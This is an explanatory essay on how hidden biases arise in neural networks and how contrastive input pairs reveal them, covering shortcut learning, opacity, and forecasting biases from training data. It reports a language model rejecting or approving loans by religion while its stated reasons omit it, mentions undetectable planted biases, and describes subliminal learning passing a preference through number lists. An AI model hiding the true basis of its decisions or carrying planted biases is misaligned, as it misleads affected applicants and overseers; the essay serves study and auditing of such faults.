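# Hidden biases in neural networks and how comparing inputs reveals them

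## What is a bias in a neural network, and why can nobody read it off the weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray or a code for each word of a loan application, and outputs numbers, such as the probability of pneumonia or of the answer "approve". Most current AI systems, including chatbots, run on neural networks. A bias in a network is a systematic shift in its outputs caused by some feature of the input. If a network approves more loans when applicants mention a religion than it would if the same applicants didn't, it has a bias in favour of mentioning a religion, whether or not anyone intended it or knows about it.

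Engineers call the settings weights. They belong to simple units called neurons, which are arranged in layers between input and output. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It then usually applies a small step, such as turning negative sums into zero, before passing the result to the next layer. The developer chooses the number of layers and neurons, and training sets the weights.

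In the simplest kind of training, the developer gathers examples with known right answers. A training program feeds an example into the network, compares the output with the right answer, and calculates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. It moves every weight a little in the better direction and takes the next example, often going through the whole collection many times. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, first train on an enormous amount of text, where the right answer is the next word. In a second round, people or programs score their responses. Through training, a network comes to respond to patterns that nobody wrote in by hand. In an image network, the first layers tend to respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper ones to combinations such as faces, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment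 with more than 100 expert contributors.

Ordinary software does what a person programmed it to do. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver. A hand-written loan program would have a line such as "reject if debt exceeds 40% of income", and an auditor worried about religion could search the code for rules about it. A trained network's code contains no such rules. It consists of instructions for multiplying and adding, which are the same for every applicant and would look much the same in a network that sorts holiday photos, because everything specific to loans is in the weights.

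### Why the weights are hard to read

A single neuron's weights can be read directly. If the weight on income is large and positive, income raises the score. Reading the weights is already harder with two layers. For example, a made-up loan network might have two inputs, "income" and "landline". "Income" is 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and "landline" is 1 if the applicant gave a landline number and 0 otherwise.

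- first neuron = max(0, income + landline − 1)
- second neuron = max(0, landline − income)
- score = first neuron − second neuron

Giving a landline number raises the score from 0 to 1 for an applicant with a high income and lowers it from 0 to −1 for an applicant with a low income. Yet the landline has the same weight, +1, in both neurons. Even someone who knew all the weights couldn't tell whether the network favours or penalises landlines overall, because that also depends on what share of applicants have high incomes.

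(Engineers call the constant −1 in the first neuron a "bias" or "bias term". This is an unlucky accident of vocabulary. Networks are full of such constants, and a network can have thousands of them without treating any two applicants differently over a landline.)

A person can work through six weights by hand, but large language models have billions. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that training usually produces a dense web in which each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to serve many functions at once. OpenAI researchers have tried forcing nearly all the weights to zero during training. They could then trace a few simple behaviours from start to finish, such as how a network picks the right closing quotation mark in a line of Python code. But their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025),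 reports that making the weights sparser makes networks less capable, and that keeping such networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. A network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, are no easier to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as long lists of numbers that people cannot easily decode.

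A network's size is only part of the reason its biases can't be read off the weights. In the made-up network, the landline had its own input. An applicant's religion in a loan letter doesn't, and neither does the hospital where an X-ray was taken. That information is spread across words or pixels and can take many forms, so no weight is labelled "religion". Philosophers call it epistemic opacity when a person doesn't know how a process produces its result. Whether the opacity is permanent in this case is a separate question.

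### What counts as a bias

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines a bias as a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. If a loan network turns down more applicants from one town than from another, the town itself may not be the cause, since incomes there may be lower. The definition is descriptive, though many people hear "bias" as an accusation, and it includes biases that people want, such as a loan network's bias towards high incomes.

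Whether a shift is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, treat bias as deviation from a standard, and point out that there are several kinds of standard (statistical, moral, legal), which can conflict when applied to the same system. They imagine a network that helps to allocate healthcare. If the present distribution of care is unjust, its developers might deliberately train it on data that reflect the distribution they would like to see, introducing a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

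*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) describes a bias that arose without a neural network. In the 2020/2021 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classrooms in alphabetical order, then were late hiring teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. Stinson also once supervised a university exam where the last alphabetical group, about 80 students whose surnames began with Z, sat in a separate hall. All but one were Asian. They had the same desks, light and paper as everyone else, so nobody was disadvantaged. Alphabetical sorting produced the same bias in both cases, but it caused an injustice only in the first.

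Some researchers doubt that bias can be described first and judged later. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and Daumé, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, found their motivations often vague, and argued that analysing bias is inherently normative. It calls for researchers to state which behaviours harm whom, and why. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) likewise argues that the mathematics rests on someone's earlier decision about what "good" is. This is a fair objection to any claim that a list of measured biases is neutral, because somebody chose which features to test. A team that checks for religion and never thinks of writing style has made a judgement about what matters. The objection is weaker against the descriptive definition itself, because people can argue about whether a bias involving religion is acceptable only after measurement has shown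 that it exists.

### Proxies and shortcuts

The sorting rule in Toronto did not include race, but it used the first letter of the surname, which carries information about race. Stinson calculated from 2000 US census data that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of people who identified as white. A feature that carries information about another in this way is a proxy for it. Deleting race from the training data therefore does not keep race out of the network's decisions if proxies such as surnames, colleges or postcodes remain.

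Training often leads a network to rely on proxies, because it favours any feature that lowers the error, regardless of why. When a feature predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason, the network learns a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Its smallest example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance dropped to random guessing because it had been sorting the pictures by position.

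Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, although a person would say that the network got the task wrong. Counting white pixels would have worked too, because the moons were smaller. The usual check could not have caught the problem. Developers normally keep a random part of their data out of training and test the network on it afterwards. That part has the same quirks as the rest, so a network using any of these rules would pass. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned to rely on position.

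Outside the laboratory, the quirks are often facts about the world. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can get far in recognising cows by detecting grass, and then fail on a cow at the beach. Collecting more photographs mostly means collecting more cows on grass. Animals also rely on unintended cues. Geirhos and colleagues retell the story of some rats that appeared to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

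### The pneumonia detector of 2018

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows a neural network using a shortcut in realistic data. The study is old, and its network, with just under seven million weights, is tiny by current standards, but few later studies show the mechanism so fully. The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the network on X-rays from the first two and kept those from Indiana for testing.

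They measured the network's performance by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai together, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

The gap arose because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. Radiologists' reports indicated it for 34.2% of the X-rays there and only 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Hiding the token would not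 have done much to conceal the source, because most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify it.

This doesn't settle whether the pneumonia network actually used the hospital. Its score fell to 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and to 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, which suggests that it did. An experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

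| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new X-rays from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospital gave away about the disease, the better the network did on familiar ground and the worse it did elsewhere.

The study's figures for Indiana are imprecise because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there, and the researchers could not rule out other differences between the patients. The results also don't show that pooling the hospitals' data was a mistake. The pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, which was below the expected 0.931 but higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 that networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone achieved there.

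Zech and colleagues could reveal this shortcut by testing at another hospital because the link between hospital and disease breaks there. Other shortcuts still work at new hospitals. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on shortcuts in medical imaging, lists chest drains among the known ones. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so a network can "detect" collapsed lungs by detecting drains. Doctors use drains everywhere, so the network may score well everywhere while missing untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study that covered up parts of medical images, found strong evidence of shortcuts in the scores for chest X-rays. It found no sign of them in the scores for glaucoma detection, but notes that they can be hidden there too. Even on new data, a network can get a good score by using any of many rules that nobody would have approved.

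### Two loan applications

We can test whether a feature matters more directly, without reading the weights, by changing that feature in an input, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the output changes. Two inputs that differ only in the feature being tested form a contrastive pair, and an experiment that compares a network's outputs on such inputs is a contrastive experiment.

Arcuschin and colleagues give an example in which Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, acted as a loan officer. It received two applications with identical financial details, one of which also included a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one application and approved the other, and its written reasons didn't mention religion. Both applications had the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model called an insurmountable concern when it rejected the one,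 but said was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the other.

A loan officer who read either answer alone would find nothing odd in it. The difference shows only when the two are compared, and a single pair might be a fluke, so establishing a bias takes many pairs and some statistics. The same idea applies to images, though editing an image is harder than adding a sentence. *RoentMod*, from March 2026, is a model that makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays to expose shortcuts in the networks that interpret them.

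The pair raises three questions for a bank considering such a model. Could anyone have predicted the bias about religion before the model made its first decision, from the training data or otherwise? How can similar biases be found, including ones nobody suspects? How much does a serious search cost, and who can be expected to pay for it?

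## Are these biases unpredictable in principle, or only hidden from us?

A bank considering Claude Sonnet 4 as a loan officer could have discovered the religion bias before the model dealt with a single customer. It only had to think of religion and run some pairs of applications, though it would have learned nothing from reading the weights. Once a network's weights have stopped changing, its outputs are predictable in principle, meaning that someone with enough information and computing power could foresee them. People often conflate what testing can reveal with what reading the weights can reveal, and conclude that neural networks are unpredictable, sometimes adding "in principle". Most of the arguments for unpredictability in principle show only that prediction can take more resources than anyone could have.

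### What philosophers mean by opacity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave the definition of epistemic opacity that later writers on neural networks adopted. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know at that time all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge, such as the steps on which trust in the result depends. So a loan network can be opaque to an applicant but not to the bank, or opaque to the bank in January and less so in June, after some testing.

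Humphreys also defined a stronger kind of opacity: a process is essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. Large networks are probably essentially opaque to every human being. A network with 100 billion weights does roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce one word, and a person doing one per second would need over 3,000 years. But even essential opacity depends on who or what is studying the process, since a computer does the same multiplications in a fraction of a second.

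Some writers blur the difference between opacity and essential opacity. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, credits Humphreys with the view that a process is epistemically opaque when a scientist can't possibly know all the relevant factors, which is close to the definition of essential opacity. This makes a network that nobody has examined sound impossible to examine. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, keeps the two apart and argues that opacity comes in degrees. That view suits neural networks well, since the OpenAI researchers who traced how a small network closes its quotation marks understood it better than before, though not completely.

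The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency, which help identify what exactly someone doesn't know. Duede applies them to neural networks.

- Algorithmic transparency means knowing the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. For a loan network, such a rule might be "reject if debt exceeds 40% of income, unless the applicant owns a house".
- Structural transparency means knowing how the program carries out those rules, which in a network means how the weights do it.
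- Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

According to Duede, neural networks lack the first two kinds of transparency. Nobody wrote the rules a network follows, so nobody can look them up, and without knowing the rules, we can't say how the weights carry them out. Run transparency mostly requires keeping good logs. Duede still calls networks fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with access can inspect every weight and compute with it.

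Stein and Raidl note in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) that Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, had already looked for the causes of opacity in neural networks. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say, in general, why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they can't say how the training data produced its weights.

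Søgaard tests a suspected cause of opacity by taking a model that people find easy to understand, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules), adding one property of neural networks, and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. Nonlinearity doesn't make it opaque. Income tax is nonlinear, with a rate that starts at a threshold, and people still understand it. The opacity also doesn't come from neurons in the middle of a network standing for nothing in particular. Physicists multiply mass by velocity and call the product momentum, and a decision tree that used momentum would still be readable.

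Size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque. A decision tree with a million nested rules is opaque even though each rule is plain, because nobody can keep them all in mind. But size isn't enough for training-opacity, since in some very large statistical models each number is a proportion that anyone can work out from the data. Training-opacity comes from learning in many small steps whose order affects the result, so even a network with two weights is training-opaque if nobody recorded the order.

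The made-up loan network with its six weights bears Søgaard out. Its neurons are nonlinear and have no obvious meaning, but a little algebra gives a full account of its bias. Let income be any number from 0 to 1. Without a landline, both neurons output 0 and so does the network. With a landline, the first neuron outputs the income and the second outputs 1 − income, so the score is

income − (1 − income) = 2 × income − 1.

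A landline therefore helps everyone with an income above 0.5 and hurts everyone below it. There's nothing more to know.

Søgaard admits that he can't prove size is the only cause of inference-opacity. Even the lack of a weight labeled "religion", which someone might call the real problem in the loan letter case, looks like a matter of size, because a quantity that combines two inputs is easy to grasp and one that combines thousands of words or pixels isn't. Size is a problem for readers, but all of a network's calculations are explicit and could be printed out, and how much of the printout a person can take in doesn't affect the network's output.

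### A pendulum and a well-tested network

A double pendulum is one pendulum hung from the end of another. Its equations of motion fit on a page, and a physics student can derive them. But if you release it twice from what looks like the same position, it soon follows two very different paths.

Stein and Raidl give an even simpler example, the logistic map, which biologists use to model how a population changes from one generation to the next. The whole law is

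next value = r × current value × (1 − current value),

where r is the growth rate. With r = 4, a population that starts at 0.51 stands at 0.53049 after ten generations. One that starts at 0.52 stands at 0.99577. On average, a small gap between two starting points doubles with every generation, so each extra decimal place in the measurement of the start buys only about three more generations of forecast. Here nothing about the process is opaque, and long forecasts still fail because nobody can measure a real population, or the angle of a real pendulum, to unlimited precision.

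A chaotic system is a bad analogy for a trained network, because the network's input can be known exactly. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, as in a chaotic system, but there is no measurement error to grow. A loan letter reaches the network as a string of digits, and anyone with a copy of the letter has exactly the same string.

A network's behavior is often easy to forecast but hard to explain. Suppose a bank takes 10,000 of its past applications at random, runs each through its model with and without a sentence about religion, and finds that the decision changes in 400 cases, or 4%. If next year's applications are similar, the bank can expect the sentence to change between about 3.6% and 4.4% of decisions, even without knowing why the model reacts to religion.

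Scientists rely on this kind of knowledge. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) discusses AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers can count on it to get nearly all of them right, though it contains no account of the physics of protein folding. It even gives the correct shape for a single chain of haemoglobin, which never takes that shape alone in nature. On one view the paper describes, people may believe a model's results if the model is reliable, which they can judge from tests, expert knowledge and the model's past successes and failures.

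The condition that next year's applications are similar is important. Buijsman and Durán also describe a network that replaced a slow physical calculation in a climate model. It was highly accurate until the sea surface warmed by more than 4°C, which took it outside its training data. They acknowledge that the account based on reliability doesn't specify where such a boundary lies. Similarly, a bank that tested its model on salaried applicants could be surprised by its results for self-employed ones. That is a good reason to test the model on self-employed applicants too, but it doesn't show that nobody could predict the result of the test.

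People can also learn what an opaque network responds to without understanding its weights. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between two kinds of properties of knots. They trained a network to predict one kind from the other, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Then they calculated how sensitive its error was to each input and found three that mattered most, which gave them a conjecture to work on. They didn't need to know how the network made its predictions, because they meant to prove the conjecture by other means.

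### Chance, rounding and the course of training

Language models often give different answers to the same question, which is probably the most common reason people call them unpredictable. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a separate program draws one token according to those probabilities. The program normally draws using random-looking numbers that a formula generates from a starting number, the random seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that engineers can make any system fully reproducible, even one that needs randomness, and that failing to do so where it matters is malpractice.

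Even if the draws came from a truly random source, such as radioactive decay, only single decisions would be unpredictable in principle; the bias would still be predictable. If the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.70 with the sentence about religion and 0.55 without it, the weights and the two texts determine that gap of 15 percentage points before anything is drawn. The probability of approval is harder to calculate when a model writes out its reasoning before it decides, because it then depends on everything the model might write along the way. There are far too many possibilities to add up, but repeated runs give a good estimate, just as a few thousand tosses show how often a bent coin lands heads.

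Hardware also adds some variation. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. In a common number format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The chips that run large networks split long sums among many small processors, and how they split them can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is selected, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

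Engineers can make the additions run in the same order every time, though this slows the computation. Even if they don't, there is no reason to expect the rounding errors to favour applicants who mention a religion over other applicants. The errors add noise, which makes a bias harder to measure.

Training is a more serious obstacle to prediction, because each small change to one weight depends on the current values of all the others, and their changes depend on its value. Stein and Raidl call this feedback, and suspect that it helps to explain why researchers have no usable formula for the final weights of a realistic network. The starting weights and the order of the examples also matter, and in one experiment an invisible change to a single training picture changed the result for 16 of 30 test pictures. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity in machine learning "may be irreducible",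 since a network without these sensitivities would learn quite differently.

Stein and Raidl are right that training is hard to foresee, but their paper doesn't show that it is unpredictable in principle, and they don't put it that way. They point out that researchers, unlike meteorologists, have full access to what they study: the learning rule, the data and the code. Researchers lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate roughly what a choice will lead to without doing the calculation. A forecaster with unlimited computing power can do the calculation. The evidence on starting weights is also looser than the comparison with chaos suggests. It comes from studies that compared different methods for drawing the weights, and Stein and Raidl concede that the argument depends on what one counts as a small change.

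A developer who kept the data, their order, the random seeds and the order of the arithmetic could repeat the training and get the same network with the same biases. But this doesn't help anyone predict a bias before the first training run. Perhaps nobody can be certain of a bias without doing the training, and we can find out only by experiment how accurately it can be guessed from the data.

Søgaard imagines a network whose randomly drawn weights happen to match those of a trained network exactly. The two would give the same output for every input. A bank that wants to know how its finished network treats religion can therefore ignore how the network was trained.

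### Running the network to see

For some processes, the only way to learn what they do may be to go through every step. Perhaps large networks are like this, and no summary shorter than the network itself would give all its outputs. The outputs would still be predictable, because the bank can run a copy of the network on an application today and know what the network will output if the same application arrives tomorrow.

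Running a network can show in advance whether a customer will suffer from a bias, even if this counts as observing the bias rather than predicting it. It doesn't explain why the network behaves that way. Engineers similarly crash a car to find out what other cars of the same model will do in a crash, rather than working it out from the blueprints. Results carry over more reliably between copies of a network, because the copies are exact.

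People have a much harder time predicting each other. Søgaard describes a doctor, Mary, who by coincidence has only ever seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows. Eric, who has bushy eyebrows and sleeps badly, gets the diagnosis and wonders whether his eyebrows influenced it. Mary may not know herself. Nobody can check by sending Eric back with thin eyebrows to a Mary who has forgotten his first visit, whereas the bank can rerun its model with only one input changed.

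The bank can't use copies of the network to predict what its customers will write next year. A model that searches the web while it works also depends on pages that don't exist yet. In both cases nobody can foresee the input, but the bank can still find out what the network would do with any input it chooses.

Another argument that these biases are unpredictable in principle comes from computer science. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. A later theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs do, so no method can tell, for every program, whether it ever treats two applicants differently because of religion. Kroll accepts that software analysis has these fundamental limits, but replies that designers can build systems that avoid them.

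The undecidability theorems don't apply to most neural networks, because they are about programs that may run forever and use unlimited memory. A network with 80 layers stops after 80 layers. A language model repeats the whole calculation for each new token, but developers limit the length of both the prompt and the answer. The theorems would apply to an idealised AI system that could run without end and store unlimited notes. Even then, they would only rule out a method that works for every program, and people could still analyse many particular programs completely.

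### Checking every input

A fixed network with inputs of limited size has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could find all its biases by trying every one. For example, a loan form with 20 boxes to tick can be filled in 1,048,576 (2^20) ways. A computer testing a thousand of these a second would finish in under 18 minutes. The bank would then know every case in which ticking a given box changes the decision, even if it still didn't understand how the network reaches its decisions.

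Checking every possible input is infeasible when the input is free text. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. If each were a computer that had checked a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked fewer than 10^107. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices for each token, there would still be 10^1000 prompts to check.

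Algebra can sometimes replace trying every case, as the landline network shows. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues studied how far this goes for ReLU networks, which are built from neurons like the ones in that example. Each neuron is either "off" and outputs zero, or "on" and passes its sum along unchanged. If we specify which neurons are on, the network reduces to simple sums, and a computer can quickly check whether any input within given limits produces a given kind of output. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

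Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" is easy to verify once someone has found an example, but computer scientists expect no method to find the answer quickly in every case. Suppose two copies of a loan network receive the same application except for the applicant's religion, and the question is whether any application makes one copy approve and the other reject. A single such pair proves the bias exists, and an auditor might find one in an afternoon. If there is no such pair, there may be no short proof of that, so the auditor may never be able to show that the network is free of the bias.

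Even if the hardest cases are impractical to solve, others can still be manageable. The same researchers wrote a program that skipped most of the on-off patterns and used it to prove several safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such neurons. Language models are vastly larger, though, and it is much harder to write a formula for "mentions a religion" than for the distance between two planes.

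The bank may not need a proof. To estimate how often a sentence about religion changes its decisions, it can run a random sample of applications with and without the sentence. A sample of a thousand gives the share of changed decisions to within about three percentage points, whether there are a million possible applications or 10^5000, because the precision depends almost entirely on the sample size. But the sample can't rule out a bias that appears in one application in a billion, and it covers only the feature somebody thought to test. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a network could plant a bias in it that no efficient test would find.

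A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) defines opacity as the inability of the person responsible to survey the steps from input to output "in a timely manner". It leaves open how much of this opacity comes from physical reality and how much from weighing costs against benefits. The two are hard to separate for the biases of a finished network. Nobody will ever check 10^5000 prompts, whatever the budget, but whether to run a thousand pairs on religion is a budget decision.

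### Who still says "in principle"?

Wood and Rebera, in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), call a system opaque in practice if its users lack the skill or time to understand it, and opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. They hold that virtually all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in both senses, and for neural networks they cite Raleigh and Knoks (2025) and Søgaard. Søgaard is an odd source to cite for this, since he attributes inference-opacity to sheer size and says that a complete record would make the training understandable too.

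Their reasons are mixed. One is that people may not yet know the mathematics that governs a system, but that only describes the current state of research. Another is that a network forms part of its own program without a human necessarily overseeing the process. This explains why nobody knows what that part contains, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could find out. They also mention systems that rewrite their own programs while running, so that nobody can tell afterwards which code was in use, though engineers could keep a log of the changes.

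Wood and Rebera are more convincing about how opacity affects the people who use such systems. They imagine a security service whose network flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the footage, sees no weapon and lets the matter drop. If the same network controls a weapon that selects its own targets out of radio range, no guard can catch the mistake. It can then kill someone, even though a person with unlimited computing power could have foreseen it.

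Vincent Müller's cases of "deep opacity" are about data rather than whether networks are unpredictable in principle. In *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), he calls opacity "shallow" when a bank's customers don't know why the system rejected them but the bank could find out, "standard" when the bank's experts don't know either, and "deep" when they can't possibly know. Analysts can establish what a particular method finds in a dataset, but not what future methods will find or what people will learn by combining it with another dataset. Nationality reveals little about most people, but a rare nationality can identify a person.

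This does bear on hidden biases, but at an earlier stage, when the training data is prepared. A developer who deletes religion from the data and promises that no proxy for it remains is making a promise that Müller thinks nobody can justify. The remedy he discusses for privacy wouldn't help much. If half the people in a survey, chosen by coin toss, answer at random, no one can tell what any individual really thinks, but the method deliberately preserves averages over many people, so it would also preserve a link between surnames and race. The bank can still change the surname to test whether the finished network reacts to it.

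Kroll objects most strongly to calling systems inscrutable. Someone chose to build the system, decided what it was for and judged it good enough to use, and others can scrutinize those decisions even if they can't scrutinize the weights. He writes that treating the system's effects as unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but they still have to meet a standard of care. Outsiders can also learn a good deal from inputs and outputs alone. His example is a review by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a risk score used in American bail decisions. The review found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

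Kroll overstates his case in places. He writes that the makers of any artefact consider its behaviour while they design and build it, and that a credit model which relies on irrelevant features such as religion should fail during validation. It will fail only if someone tests whether it relies on religion, and a bank reading Claude Sonnet 4's written reasons would have had no hint that it should run that test. Kroll was also writing in 2018, mostly about systems built for a definite purpose. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot may never have written requirements for lending. A bank that wants to use one for loans can write its own, decide which features of an application must not change the outcome, and test whether they do before the first customer applies.

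## Can a bias be foreseen from the training data?

A bank can find out what a finished network will do by running it, but developers choose the data before training and would like to know then which biases the data will produce. They could find out by doing the full training run, but a useful forecast has to take less computation than that and work from the data alone, or from the data and the starting model.

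### Biases that pay during training

The easiest biases to foresee are those that help a network get the right answer in training. In the pneumonia study, anyone who compared how common the disease was at the two hospitals could have guessed that a network would learn to tell the hospitals apart. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark lesions they thought were cancerous.

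A bias can increase a model's reward in training even if nobody intends it to. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model this way on multiple-choice arithmetic, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a particular option, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

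A hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. Answers that agree with it therefore tend to earn more reward, and training makes agreement more common, even where the hint is wrong. Soubki and colleagues track this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s.

Here s is 1 for an answer that follows the hint and 0 for one that doesn't. ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose half of the model's answers follow the hint, and one step makes each of those 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 55%.

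The equation closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured, but it can't forecast them because ω is known only after the step is over. A developer could make a rough forecast without the equation by checking whether the hints in the training data are right more often than chance, but would first have to think of the hints, which is the hard part.

### Same data, different seeds

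Two networks trained on the same data can end up with different biases. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on the standard test.

They illustrate the idea with an epidemic. Early case numbers show only how fast the epidemic is growing, which is the number of people each patient infects per day minus the rate at which patients stop being infectious. Suppose each patient infects 0.3 people a day for 10 days. The growth rate is 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2 per day. If each patient instead infects 0.7 people a day for 2 days, the growth rate is 0.7 − 1/2, which is also 0.2. Both cases fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so its training data can leave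 far more undetermined.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model from Google. They trained five copies from scratch on the same text. Then they fine-tuned each copy 20 times, training it further on a smaller set of examples to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The resulting 100 networks differed only in their random seeds, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test.

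The researchers also ran a stress test, which looks for a weakness that the standard test can miss. It used sentences such as "The mechanic told the customer that she had finished the repair." The meaning of the sentence shows that "she" is the mechanic, but a network can also be influenced by the fact that few mechanics are women. For each network, the researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender shifted its answers for different professions, and correlated these shifts with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation to the job statistics, and 1 a perfect match. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as earlier researchers had found between different types of model. A network's score on the standard test was almost no help in predicting its correlation.

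The same thing happened with images. Fifty networks that differed only in their random seeds had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

The direction of the bias about professions could have been foreseen, but not its exact strength. All 100 correlations were positive, as anyone who knows what people write about nurses and mechanics could have predicted. The strength varied with the seed, which fits the conclusion of D'Amour and colleagues that arbitrary choices such as the starting weights can determine a network's real-world behaviour "in unpredictable ways". A developer who can afford to train several networks can forecast a range for the strength and then keep the least biased network, with little or no loss of accuracy. This is realistic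 for a small network but much less so for a large language model, because even one pretraining run is very expensive, and in the BERT experiment the pretraining seed also affected the bias.

### Number lists that pass on a preference

Some training data produce a bias that no one would find by reading them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described such a case, which they called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on only those lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

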